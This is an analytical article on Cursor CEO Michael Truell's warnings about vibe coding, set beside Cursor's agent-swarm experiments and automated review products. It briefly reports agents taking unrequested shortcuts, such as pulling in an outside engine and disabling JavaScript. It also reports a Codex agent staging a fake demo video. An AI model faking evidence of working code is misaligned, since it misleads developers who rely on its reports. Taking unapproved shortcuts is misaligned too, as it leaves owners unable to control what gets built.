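# Michael Truell's warnings about vibe coding and building on unread AI code

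## Vibe coding, Cursor and what Truell said in December 2025

Michael Truell is the chief executive of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. In December 2025 he warned a conference audience in San Francisco about vibe coding, which means having AI build software without looking at the code it writes. He said people who work that way build on "shaky foundations", and things start to crumble as they add more. His warning about software quality is interesting partly because his business depends on AI writing code, and because Cursor turned in 2026 to cloud agents, which work on their own remote computers without a developer watching.

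Truell started the company, originally named Anysphere, in 2022 with three other graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger. All four appear in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, where the host introduces Cursor as a code editor (a program for writing and changing code) based on VS Code, Microsoft's popular editor. Cursor's editor, first released in 2023, predicts a developer's next edits and carries out tasks described in plain English. By November 2025 the company had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, and investors valued it at $29.3 billion, according to Nolan's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, for $60 billion according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

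Some vocabulary is necessary for what follows. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in many steps, editing files and running programs itself. In a professional team, neither a developer nor an agent normally writes straight into the shared project. They submit a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and somebody or something checks it before it goes in. That checking is code review. It can consist of human reading, where a person examines the code itself, or of automated review, where tests, analysis tools or other AI agents do the checking. (Someone who only tries out a demonstration or glances at the test results has checked the program, but has not read the code.)

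Technical debt means shortcuts and poor structure that make later changes slower or riskier. Suppose a shop's software stores each customer's address in two places. This works at first. A year later, a developer adds a page where customers can change their address, but the page updates only one copy, and parcels start going to old addresses.

### Karpathy's coinage

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X. O'Toole (2025), in a message to a mailing list about language, dates the post to 2 February 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the full text on his blog. Karpathy described a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed and no longer read the diffs, which show the changed lines. He pasted error messages back in without comment, and if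 the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could readily follow.

Two details of Karpathy's post matter for Truell's later remarks. Karpathy himself set a limit on vibe coding, calling it "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". He also named Cursor's Composer feature, running one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, as the tool good enough to make vibe coding possible.

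The phrase soon spread to almost any programming with AI. In *Vibe Coding*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) objects to this looser usage. He notes that many experienced programmers now let AI write all their code, but they review it and care about its internal structure, so they have not forgotten that it exists. Fowler calls this agentic programming and wants to distinguish it from vibe coding because the two have different consequences. Truell also uses "vibe coding" in the narrow sense.

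### Truell's interviews earlier in 2025

Truell gave two long interviews earlier that year, both of which circulate as reposted transcripts. In *Michael Truell*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, he described Cursor's goal as a world "after code". Developers would write and directly edit the logic of their software in a form much shorter than today's programming languages and closer to English. Humans would stay "in the driver's seat", and an engineer would come to feel like a "logic designer", thinking more about what the software should do and less about how it does it. He disagreed with people who expect programmers to keep typing formal languages much as they do now. He also disagreed with those who expect programming to become a chat with a bot, because a text box gives a person too little precision.

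The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked whether this was vibe coding. Truell said it was related, then gave what amounts to an early version of his December warning. He said that people who generate a lot of code without understanding the details quickly "create something that's big enough that you can't change". This is arguably clearer than his later image of a crumbling house, because it describes the specific failure, which is losing the ability to make the next change. He also complained that the AI makes decisions the person can't control.

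Truell's remedy was tools that would give people control over the details even "when they don't really understand the code", rather than more reading. He expected that engineers could eventually be less careful, but said the field was still very far from that point. For the present, according to *Michael Truell on Cursor and the World After Code*, a set of unofficial notes on the episode, he recommended specifying a little, reviewing what comes back and then specifying a little more, rather than writing one giant specification and inspecting the result at the end.

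In *Why tech is racing to adopt AI coding*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder that Metacast (2025) lists under 4 August, Casey Newton asked Truell how much vibe coding went on in Cursor. Truell answered that the product was mainly for people who build software for a living, and that vibe coding was "not where the company makes most of its money". He saw some of it as entertainment, projects that people pick up for a while and put aside. He said the rest happened at work, where designers made prototypes or staff who deal with customers contributed small bug fixes. He expected this workplace use to grow, but thought the world was still "a decent bit away" from letting anyone build professional-grade software.

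In the same interview he said Cursor's ultimate goal was a world in which you can "develop professional-grade software, perhaps without even really looking at the code". He talked about developers handing work to many AI helpers in parallel and understanding the results without having to read every line. He had recently told the analyst Ben Thompson that professional engineers might hand over 20 to 25 percent of their work from start to finish within six to 12 months. He told Newton that in a year or so, if things went well, AI working from high-level instructions could perhaps do more than half of programming as it then existed.

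Four months before he warned against not looking at the code, Truell had said that not looking at the code was roughly where he hoped to end up. The two statements are consistent if the warning is about the AI available at the time and the hope is about later AI with better tools around it. But the warning would then be much less permanent than his remark about houses and foundations makes it sound.

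### The remarks at Fortune Brainstorm AI

Truell spoke at Fortune Brainstorm AI, the business magazine's conference in San Francisco on 8 and 9 December 2025. Fortune (2025) posted a recording of the event without a transcript. The written account of the warning is a 25 December article by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’*, which mixes direct quotation with paraphrase.

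In the quoted parts, Truell first described a change in programming, saying that "more and more, you can take a step back from the code" and ask an AI to do whole tasks. He defined vibe coding as a method in which "you kind of close your eyes and you don't look at the code" and leave the AI to "go build the thing for you". He warned that if people do this and have AIs "build things with shaky foundations", then as they add another floor (he said "another floor" four times) "things start to kind of crumble". In the headline, the quotation is "things start to crumble", without his "kind of".

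Quiroz-Gutierrez, partly paraphrasing, writes that Truell compared vibe coding to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is going on under the floorboards or with the wiring. In another paraphrase, Truell says the method may be perfect for quickly mocking up a game or a website, but things can go wrong in more advanced programming. Both paraphrases are probably fair, but the phrasing may not be his.

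The article also links vibe coding with "amateur builders or inexperienced AI users", but that description is Fortune's, not Truell's. His definition depends on whether anyone looks at the code and doesn't mention skill. An engineer with 20 years' experience who accepts every change unread is vibe coding by that definition. Karpathy was already an accomplished AI researcher when he vibe coded.

Truell argued that Cursor serves both ways of working. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's paraphrase, it helps expert customers get into the fine detail of their code. Truell also said that "in the places where you want to take a step back", the programmer can ask the AI to do something end-to-end. His complaint was therefore about delegating everything and never looking at the code, not about delegation itself.

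Fortune republished the story on 27 March 2026 as *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds ‘shaky foundations’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), with new subheadings and a newer valuation of the company. A note at the end gives the original publication date. The March article uses the same quotations from December, so it is not a second warning.

Nolan's article on the day of the appearance covers Cursor's internal use of AI and a University of Chicago study of Cursor's customers, but doesn't mention vibe coding. Citing the study, Truell said he had been surprised that senior engineers were accepting the AI's code at higher rates than junior ones. This gives some reason to doubt that trusting the AI is a beginner's habit, although the senior engineers may have read the code before accepting it, or may have made better requests.

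On 19 December, before the vibe coding article appeared, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* that Cursor was buying Graphite, whose product helps teams review changes and decide when they are ready to ship. Truell told Nolan that code review was "increasingly becoming a bottleneck" because writing code had become much faster while most teams still reviewed it as they had three years earlier. He said review was therefore taking up a larger share of people's time, and he praised Graphite for improving both its speed and its accuracy. That same month, he also warned against leaving code unread.

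### Truell's commercial interest

Truell had reasons to distinguish Cursor from vibe coding. Nine months before the conference, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) had listed Cursor as a vibe coding platform alongside Bolt, a tool that builds apps from written prompts, and had described vibe coding as something for people who cannot code. Cursor earned most of its money from professional engineers, whose employers are unlikely to want a tool that isn't suited to serious work. Deutscher (2026) still used the label in a June 2026 headline, *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*.

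Truell also had a less obvious interest in people reading their code, because Cursor is a code editor. If people could build serious software without looking at the code, they would have less need of an editor and could give their instructions straight to an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both supplied models to Cursor and competed with it. Three days after the conference opened, Nolan (2025), in *Cursor has growing revenue and a $29 billion valuation*, reported Truell's view that Cursor had little to fear from them because it could pick the best models from every supplier and put them in the best interface. A few months later, Garfinkle (2026), in *Cursor’s crossroads*, took the threat more seriously, writing that competition from the two companies could halt Cursor's growth.

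However, Truell also had a commercial reason to praise vibe coding without reservation. Cursor sold end-to-end delegation too, and by the summer of 2025 it was charging according to the computing work that customers' requests used, so customers who handed over longer tasks could end up paying more.

The better reason to take the warning seriously is that people outside Cursor had reached a similar view. In March 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that vibe coding was fun and useful for prototypes but failed to produce maintainable code for software that real users depend on. Fowler recommends it for disposable software with a small audience. Neither offers measurements, and agreement among experienced programmers is fairly weak evidence about a technology that changes every few months, but it does at least show that the claim is not just Cursor's marketing.

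### What the argument assumes

Truell offered a picture of a house and left the reasoning to his listeners. To get from unread code to a crumbling project, the argument needs at least these premises:

- AI makes structural mistakes. The kind that matters is a poor decision about how the parts of a program fit together, like the address stored twice, and not a typing slip that stops the program from running. On Decoder Truell gave a reason to expect such mistakes: the field had no very good way for a model to learn an entire code base, to absorb the context of an organization or to learn from its errors. An agent with only part of a project in view can write something that works perfectly well by itself and fits badly with the rest.
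- Nothing else catches them. Tests mostly check what a program does, and a badly structured program can do everything its tests ask for. The duplicate address would pass until somebody wrote a test that changed one copy and looked at the other.
- Later work depends on them. A bad decision in a corner that nobody touches again costs little. The added floors in Truell's picture stand for features that rest on the bad decision and make it more expensive to undo.

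The comparison with a house is easiest to doubt on the point that later work depends on earlier work. Programmers do replace the foundations of working software, though replacing those of a standing building is expensive. If an agent could replace software foundations overnight for a few dollars, old mistakes would matter much less. Fowler considers this possibility and judges that low-quality code has so far been hard to modify even for AI, and that good structure helps AI as it helps people. But he allows that stronger models might learn to handle code no matter how tangled it is.

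A small calculation shows how the premises work together. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a project grows through 200 changes and each has a 2% chance of introducing a structural flaw. With no checking, about 200 × 0.02 = 4 flaws remain. If checking catches 80% of flaws as they arrive, 0.8 remain on average. Now suppose that an average of 100 later changes come to rest on each flaw. The unchecked project has about 400 dependent changes and the checked one about 80. (A change that rests on two flaws counts twice, which is how a project of 200 changes can contain 400 of them.)

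In general, the number of dependent changes is N × p × (1 − c) × d, where N is the number of changes, p is the chance of a flaw in each, c is the share of flaws that checking catches, and d is the average number of later changes that depend on each uncaught flaw.

The figure of 100 is a worst case. A flaw that arrives at a random point in 200 changes has about 100 changes after it, and the example assumes that all of them depend on it. Real projects have separate parts, so d would be smaller. But if d grows in proportion to the project, the total number of dependent changes grows with the square of the project's size. An unchecked mock-up of 20 changes would have 0.4 flaws with about 10 changes depending on each, or 4 dependent changes in all. An unchecked project of 400 changes would have 8 flaws with about 200 depending on each, or 1,600. This is a fair model of Truell's image of adding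 floors to a building, and it explains why he could be relaxed about a quick game or website.

The formula has no term for who does the checking:

| Who checks (invented figures) | Share of flaws caught | Flaws remaining | Dependent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 4 | 400 |
| A careful human reader | 80% | 0.8 | 80 |
| An automated check | 80% | 0.8 | 80 |
| A hurried human reader | 40% | 2.4 | 240 |

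If a person and an automated check catch the same share of flaws, they leave the project in the same state. Truell's argument therefore supports checking code, but not specifically having people read it. For that, he would need a further premise, most naturally that people who read code notice structural flaws that automated review misses. If automated review has already cut the 400 flaws to 80 and a reader then finds half of those, 40 remain. But if the reader misses the same flaws as the automated review, reading takes an engineer's afternoon without removing any more flaws. The hurried reader in the table is also a real concern, given what Truell told Nolan about the load on reviewers.

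Another possible premise is that people need to read the code to understand the project well enough to direct the next piece of work, even if they find no flaws. This is close to Truell's complaint on Lenny's Podcast about losing control, and the calculation doesn't account for it. He seems to have thought either premise was true of 2025 but not of programming in general, since his company was aiming for professional software whose code nobody really looks at, which would otherwise have been a strange goal.

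## Cursor's experiments with code written by agent swarms, January to July 2026

About five weeks after Truell warned against building on code that nobody looks at, his company published an experiment in which people could hardly have read the code as it was written. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an article by Wilson Lin dated 14 January 2026 on Cursor's website, describes how an agent swarm (many coding agents working at once on one project) spent close to a week building a web browser. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, or roughly 100 lines a minute, day and night. Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, also couldn't correct the agents during a run. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he could only stop it.

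By Truell's definition, this was vibe coding on a very large scale. It was consistent with his advice, because he had made an exception for quick mock-ups and Lin never meant people to use the browser, FastRender. But a browser is a good place to look for the crumbling that Truell predicted, because so many of its parts depend on other parts. The code that positions a paragraph on the screen relies on the code that works out the page's styles, and both rely on the code that reads the page.

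### Planners and workers

Lin began with agents of equal rank. Each one used a shared file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and record its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Lin then replaced the locks with a check that rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents still picked small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard parts of the browser.

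So Lin gave them ranks. He did this through the harness, the software around the models that gives agents their roles, tools and rules for working together. The final version, according to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up article, works like this:

1. A root planner is responsible for the whole job. It divides the job into tasks and writes no code.
2. If part of the job is too big, the planner gives it to a subplanner, which can divide it again.
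3. A worker takes one task and completes it on its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers or any view of the wider project.
4. The worker sends back a report on what it did, including concerns and surprises, and the planner uses this to decide what to do next.

At the peak, around 2,000 agents were running, about 300 on each machine. The design kept them busy, but each worker had only a partial view of the project, the weakness Truell had described on Decoder. Lin had tried adding an "integrator", an agent that checked quality across the whole project before work went in. He removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

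### The browser and its critics

Truell announced the browser on X, writing that it "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew over 6 million views. Truell put the browser's size at more than 3 million lines of code, Lin's article at over 1 million, and Willison later at about 1.6 million. Cursor's two articles on the browser don't explain why the figures differ. The counts may come from different dates, or some may include other people's code stored inside the project.

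Two days after Lin's article, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser (turn its code into a program that can run) and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also reports that none of the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly, and that recent pull requests were merged even though the project's automated checks were failing. The programmer calls the code "AI slop" and complains that Cursor gave readers no working version to try.

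Lin replied on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the name wilsonzlin, that he had added a newer snapshot that fixed the build. He said the harness sometimes left the project incomplete but did converge on working code. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post named after Lin's article, reports a successful build on 19 January. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was readable, though a closing quotation mark was repeated. Willison was very impressed, having predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029.

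The complaint about the missing working version was fair. The suggestion that the browser had never compiled was probably wrong. The 100 failed commits are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because at its peak the swarm made about 1,000 commits an hour, or 100 every six minutes.

The other dispute was over how much code the agents had borrowed. Truell's post described a "from-scratch" rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into a picture) and a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. A Hacker News commenter, nindalf, found html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs in the project's list of outside software. The first two are components of Servo, an existing browser engine, so nindalf concluded that Cursor's browser was just Servo "with extra steps". A defender replied that the project used Servo's code only for jobs such as splitting up HTML and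 matching styles to elements, and that another outside library, Taffy, handled two kinds of page layout. wilsonzlin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, but denied that they had only joined libraries together.

So "from scratch" was an overstatement, though the agents did write a great deal of code. Lin told Willison that he never specified which libraries the agents could use. One agent apparently brought in an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for others to finish the project's own. When Lin demonstrated the browser, JavaScript was off because the agents had disabled it. An owner would want to know about these choices, which are easy to miss from a screenshot.

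embedding-shapes then built a browser too. Over three days, one person directing one agent produced 20,000 lines that displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries (Rust is the programming language both projects used). Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found the code "pretty readable" and the result a very solid basic renderer. It attempted much less than Cursor's browser, so the comparison isn't exact, but an 80-fold difference in length is hard to put down to missing features alone.

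Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) measured the structure of the published code with the firm's analysis tool, which scores how easily people can understand, change and test a program. FastRender got 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture, because its components were too entangled. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a codebase scoring four. It sells the tool, so it has an interest in finding bad code, and it didn't try making changes with agents. Still, the browser displayed pages while the code underneath was in poor condition, which is close to what Truell said would happen.

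### A steady number of errors

The builds failed partly because Lin chose to let commits with small errors through. He had at first required every commit to be free of errors, but this made the swarm very slow. A single typo could stop every agent, as workers left their own tasks to fix it and many interfered with one another's repairs. Under the looser rule, he relied on other agents to fix errors soon after they were committed. According to Lin, the error rate stayed "small and constant". For software that people will use, he suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and fix the errors in that separate copy before release.

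A calculation with invented numbers shows why the errors needn't pile up. Suppose the swarm makes 1,000 commits an hour and 3% of them break something, adding 30 errors an hour. If each error lasts 20 minutes before an agent fixes it, about 30 × 1/3 = 10 errors are open at any moment, however long the swarm runs. The program would therefore almost never compile, since one error is enough to prevent it. This fits what embedding-shapes found.

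But the error rate stays level only because agents can detect these errors. A compiler reports a typo at once but not a structural flaw like the duplicate address, so such flaws can accumulate while the count of visible errors stays flat. Lin's steady error rate is therefore a good sign about broken builds but very weak evidence about technical debt.

### An architecture that could not grow

Lin's follow-up article describes a structural problem. The agents built the first version of the browser, which was meant to work without JavaScript, on an architecture "unfit to evolve into a full browser". He calls this "a failure of the initial specification", meaning that the agents followed their instructions but the instructions were not good enough.

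That is probably true, but Truell's warning still applies to the project. People rarely know at the start everything they will want from software, just as a customer who asks for four walls and a roof may want another floor next year. An engineer who read the code in the first days might have seen that JavaScript would not fit. The Hacker News commenter polyglotfacto concluded that an expert in web standards, not an agent, should draft the architecture. Lin's remedy was to spend more time on the instructions, which also puts a person in charge of the design, but before the work starts.

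A later run counts against Truell, or at least against his house analogy. It split the browser from one large block into many self-contained packages. The project was then "in a heavily broken state", in Lin's words, but the agents got it working within a few days. They could also work several times faster on the new structure because they spent less time waiting for the compiler. Human teams find this sort of restructuring slow and risky enough to put off for years.

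The restructuring wasn't free, though Lin doesn't say what it cost. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of several million dollars, at list prices, for the original browser experiment. Somebody also has to discover that the foundations are bad before they can be fixed. In a research project with no users, discovering this late wastes only computing time.

### Rebuilding SQLite

In July Cursor ran a better-controlled test. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and describes a new harness that he tested against the old one. The task was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database engine, in Rust. The agents got its 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests, a working copy of the program or internet access.

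Most of the changes to the harness deal with agents getting in each other's way:

| Problem | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and may not hand the same question to two parts of the swarm |
| Two planners keep reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to them |
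| Workers overwrite colliding changes or abandon their own | A neutral agent combines the two |
| Popular files grow until everybody collides in them | Workers flag the file, and an outside agent splits it up |
| Agents avoid changing core code even when it needs changing | An agent may break it on purpose and leave a comment explaining why |

The permission to break core code bears most directly on Truell's argument. When an agent changes core code, everything built on the old design stops compiling. The agents that hit those errors find the comment and adapt their own parts. In effect, Cursor had given the swarm a procedure for replacing core code while other agents were still building on it.

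Lin graded the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known correct answers. It served as a held-out test suite, because the agents never saw it and didn't know it existed. He tried four mixes of models, each with the old and the new harness and the same time budget: GPT-5.5 in both roles, Grok 4.5 in both roles, Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5 workers, and Fable 5 planning for Composer 2.5 workers. (Composer is Cursor's own, cheaper model.)

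The new harness did better with every mix. After four hours, its runs had passed 73% to 85% of the suite, compared with 11% to 77% for the old harness, and all four of its runs later reached 100%. The four-hour scores are only a rough guide, because some agents built broad foundations first and scored low until a late jump.

In the Grok 4.5 runs, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new swarm's pace, but most of them seem to have been wasted effort. It ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where agents had made incompatible changes to the same code, before Lin paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. A single file accounted for 7,771 of the old swarm's conflicts, and 1,173 agents had worked on it. The old swarm also spread its work over 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database query language, while the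 new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

With Fable 5 as the planner, both harnesses eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one 9,908. The test results didn't show that one database was six and a half times as long as the other. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old harness reached 97% with 19,013 lines and the new one 100% with 4,645. Shorter code isn't always better, but together with the three SQL packages in the Grok run, these figures suggest a lot of duplication, which supports Truell's premise that tests can miss bad structure.

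The same figures count against a stronger reading of Truell's warning, that code stays in order only if a person reads it. No one read each change in the new runs, yet the code's structure improved. In the previous section's calculation, better coordination lowers the chance that a change introduces a flaw (p), and automated review raises the share of flaws caught (c). People still mattered, but they contributed by studying how earlier swarms had failed and rewriting the rules rather than by reading the code.

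### Stacked reviewers

Automated review was the part of the new harness most directly aimed at Truell's worry. Lin writes that a swarm has to correct itself "before small mistakes become foundational", which is close to Truell's own language. Cursor tried different models as reviewers and varied what they were given: some got a full record of the worker's actions, some only the finished work, and some only the codebase. No kind of reviewer caught every problem, but reviewers that missed different problems caught more together.

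The share of flaws that gets past several reviewers depends heavily on how different their blind spots are. If three reviewers each catch 60% of flaws and their misses are independent, only 6.4% of flaws (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, 40% get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. AI models learn from much of the same material, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between.

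Lin says review cost much less than the work it checked, and he suspects it contributed a great deal to the quality of the runs. His evidence doesn't establish this, because Cursor changed the coordination rules, the version control system and the review all at once, and he reports no run without reviewers. He also doesn't say how many flaws the reviewers found. Using them was still a marked change from the browser swarm, where he had removed the central quality check.

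### How far the SQLite result goes

Cursor ran the test itself, on a task it picked because the old swarm had struggled with it, which makes a large improvement more likely. Lin reports one old and one new run for each mix. The models had probably been trained on SQLite's public source code, so the problem was not entirely new to them even though Cursor withheld the code during the runs.

The manual matters more, because few software projects begin with 835 pages that settle what the program should do, and the browser had already shown what happens when the instructions leave something out. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), a blog analysis that gets at least one detail of the experiments wrong, sensibly points out that most product teams are still working out what to build. It also notes that the test suite checks query results but not crash recovery or use of the database by several programs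 at once. A database could therefore pass every test and still lose data in a power cut.

Lin writes that Cursor reviewed the code by hand after each run for cheating and shortcuts, and checked that the agents hadn't built only the parts that tests would cover. But the code Cursor published comes from a different run, in which Opus 4.8 worked alone, so outsiders can't use it to check the line counts. Cursor graded that run only informally. Lin says the published code looks great at an "initial glance", but that "we have not done a deeper manual analysis".

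The costs make it more plausible to get around Truell's argument by throwing bad code away and starting again. The runs ranged from $1,339 for the Opus and Composer mix to $10,565 for GPT-5.5 alone. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the other two at $1,928 and $2,234. Five months earlier, Software Improvement Group had argued against regenerating software every week, partly because of the expense. That objection is much weaker at these prices for a program of this size. The group's other objection still holds, because each new version must be tested again for security and reliability, and most companies have no test suite comparable to sqllogictest.

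Truell warned about building further on unread AI code, but nobody extended these databases once they were finished. The manual did not change during the work, which ended when the tests passed. Lin reports no trial in which agents made the same few hundred changes to the 64,305-line engine and the 9,908-line engine. Such a trial would let Cursor compare the cost and the number of things that break in each.

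## Cursor's products and the decline of human reading, February to November 2026

Cursor's engineers extend the company's own product every day, whereas nobody extended the SQLite databases after they passed their tests. By February 2026, the engineers were merging a good deal of code from cloud agents into the product. Truell described this change in an essay, *The third era of AI software development*, on 26 February, two months after Fortune published his warning.

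In the first era, AI suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. In the second, developers gave an agent a task, reviewed its work and prompted it again. In the third, cloud agents work on larger tasks for longer, and the developer's job is to build the "factory" that makes the software. The agents return videos, logs and live previews, so a developer can judge a change without reading the changed lines first. Cloud agents already wrote 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's engineers merged, a figure InfoQ (2026) repeats.

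The 35% figure covers only who wrote the pull requests, so a person may still have read every one before merging. It also counts a one-line fix the same as a new feature. According to InfoQ, 2.5 times as many Cursor users relied on Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature, as on agents in March 2025. About a year later, twice as many used agents as Tab.

In March 2026 Truell posted that Cursor's cloud agents had made over a million commits in two weeks, "essentially all AI", according to gu-log's *Cursor CEO* (2026). That is more than 70,000 a day, but the old SQLite swarms showed that commit counts are poor evidence of useful work. The announcement he was sharing, that Cursor would now show its customers "demos, not diffs", is more telling.

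When Cursor introduced version 3 of its product in spring 2026, it said agents now wrote most of its own code. It promised developers a higher level of abstraction "with the ability to dig deeper when you want", which made reading the code optional. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, Truell said he was excited about companies having software factories that are "always improving their software on autopilot".

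A video is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced a convincing video of a feature working before a certain commit and failing after it. Luu tried the feature by hand and found that the agent had staged the recording in an artificial browser environment. This is one anecdote about a Cursor competitor's agent, and Luu went on to use agents more heavily. Luu caught the fake by running the program, so the anecdote supports independent checking more than reading code.

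### Projects

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, an all-stock merger, took effect on 14 August, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Four weeks later Cursor released Projects, which Alexi Robbins and Lindh, in *Introducing Projects*, call the concrete implementation of Truell's third era. A new feature typically goes like this:

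1. An engineer tells a coordinator, an agent that writes no code itself, what to build.
2. The coordinator sends out agents to study the existing software. They record what they learn in files that every agent on the project shares.
3. The coordinator makes a plan and hands parts of it to other agents, which write and test the code in parallel.
4. After release, the coordinator can monitor logs and handle bug reports. It can also follow a chat channel or run on a schedule, and start new work without anyone prompting it.

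This is close to the planners and workers of the browser experiment, except that a project is meant to keep its memory for months.

In a migration, agents make the same kind of change across a codebase. Robbins and Lindh write that engineers review each pull request closely at first, but "as the fixes hold up, you review less". One Cursor engineer, who runs a project to keep the product's visual design consistent, used to review every fix. Now the coordinator scans every new pull request and adds an automatic rule whenever it finds the same mistake twice, while the engineer checks in where needed. The project is on track to touch 20 to 100 pull requests a day.

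It is sensible to read less as trust grows, as people do with new colleagues, but a short run of good work is weaker evidence than it may seem. If each change has a 2% chance of a structural flaw, the invented figure from the first section, then the chance that the first 30 pull requests in a migration of 300 contain no flaw is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. So more often than not, an engineer who reads those 30 perfectly will find nothing wrong and relax, and the other 270 will contain about five flaws (270 × 0.02 = 5.4). To be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below 2%, the engineer would need 149 clean pull requests in a row, about half the migration.

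Migrations are probably an easier case than feature work, which is more varied, because their changes resemble one another and a mistake in one is likely to turn up early in others. Whether code "holds up" is also an imperfect test, because code with a design flaw can run for a long time, as it did for a year at the shop that stored each address twice.

According to Cursor's own data, new users of Projects merge 30% more pull requests, and people who mainly work through Projects merge six times as many. Robbins and Lindh don't explain the comparison. The heaviest users may have been merging more to begin with, and a tool suited to migrations of a few hundred pull requests will produce a lot of them.

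### Larger changes and less time to read them

Cursor's usage data show why it is getting harder for developers to read all their code. On its Insights page, the company reports that the median pull request has more than doubled in size since the first week of January 2026, and that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled. Its most engaged users also divide their attention, with 86.6% having started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth.

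People tire quickly when they read code. *What Is Code Review For?*, on blog.glyph.im, cites research suggesting that a reviewer can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time. A reviewer who reads a 600-line pull request in one sitting exceeds that limit and starts to resemble the hurried reader described in the first section.

People still turn down or abandon many of the pull requests that cloud agents produce. In June 2026, they merged 67% of those from one-message conversations and 59% of those from conversations with 12 or more turns. They may have decided against the others after reading the code, or after watching a video in which a button did the wrong thing.

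Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on the public code site GitHub, offers a rough outside measure of how often people review agents' code. Of 268 merged pull requests by agents in significant public projects, 45.5% had a human reviewer, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Amplifying says the index is still in development. The figure could understate or overstate how much code people read, since a developer who works alone can read an agent's code without leaving a review, and a listed reviewer may only have glanced at it.

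### What Cursor offers in place of reading

Cursor's main reviewer is Bugbot, an AI that looks for bugs in pull requests. In February the company added Autofix, which starts cloud agents to repair what Bugbot finds and test the result. Developers merged over 35% of Autofix's changes, according to a summary by Plushcap (2026). The figure suggests that many of the fixes were useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs Bugbot missed.

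Two more products followed on 23 September. Lalkaka writes in *Bots for the last mile* that Cursor built them because everything after the pull request is still slow, even though writing code no longer is. Security Reviewer reads every pull request in the context of the whole codebase and traces the path of a user's input from where it enters to where it ends up. It might detect, for example, that a permission check stopped running after somebody reorganized the code. A chart in the announcement shows developers accepting 60–70% of its comments, up from 45–50%.

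Rollouts monitors code changes after they are merged. It reads each change beforehand and writes a monitoring plan that lists the risks, the intended effects and the places where the company's measurements would miss a problem. Once the change is live, it compares those measurements with the baseline. If something gets worse, it can alert the programmer, pause the release or prepare a reversal for a person to approve.

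In October Cursor began selling the framework behind these reviewers so customers could build their own. Lalkaka explains in *Introducing the Agent SDK* that such an agent can assess how risky a change is, send it to the right team, and approve it if it meets the team's policy. A policy could therefore let some changes through without anyone looking at them. A team at Cursor used the framework to build kb-reviewer, which compares every pull request in Cursor's main codebase with a record of past lessons and flags contradictions. Of the tools described here, kb-reviewer comes closest to checking foundations, because it can flag a change that contradicts a design decision the coding agent knew nothing about, but only if someone has already learned the relevant lesson and written it down.

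Graphite is a different kind of purchase because its product helps people review code. In *Building the future of software development with Cursor*, Lutsky (2025) announced that Graphite had signed a definitive agreement to join Cursor and would continue as an independent product. Cursor's cloud agents now work inside Graphite.

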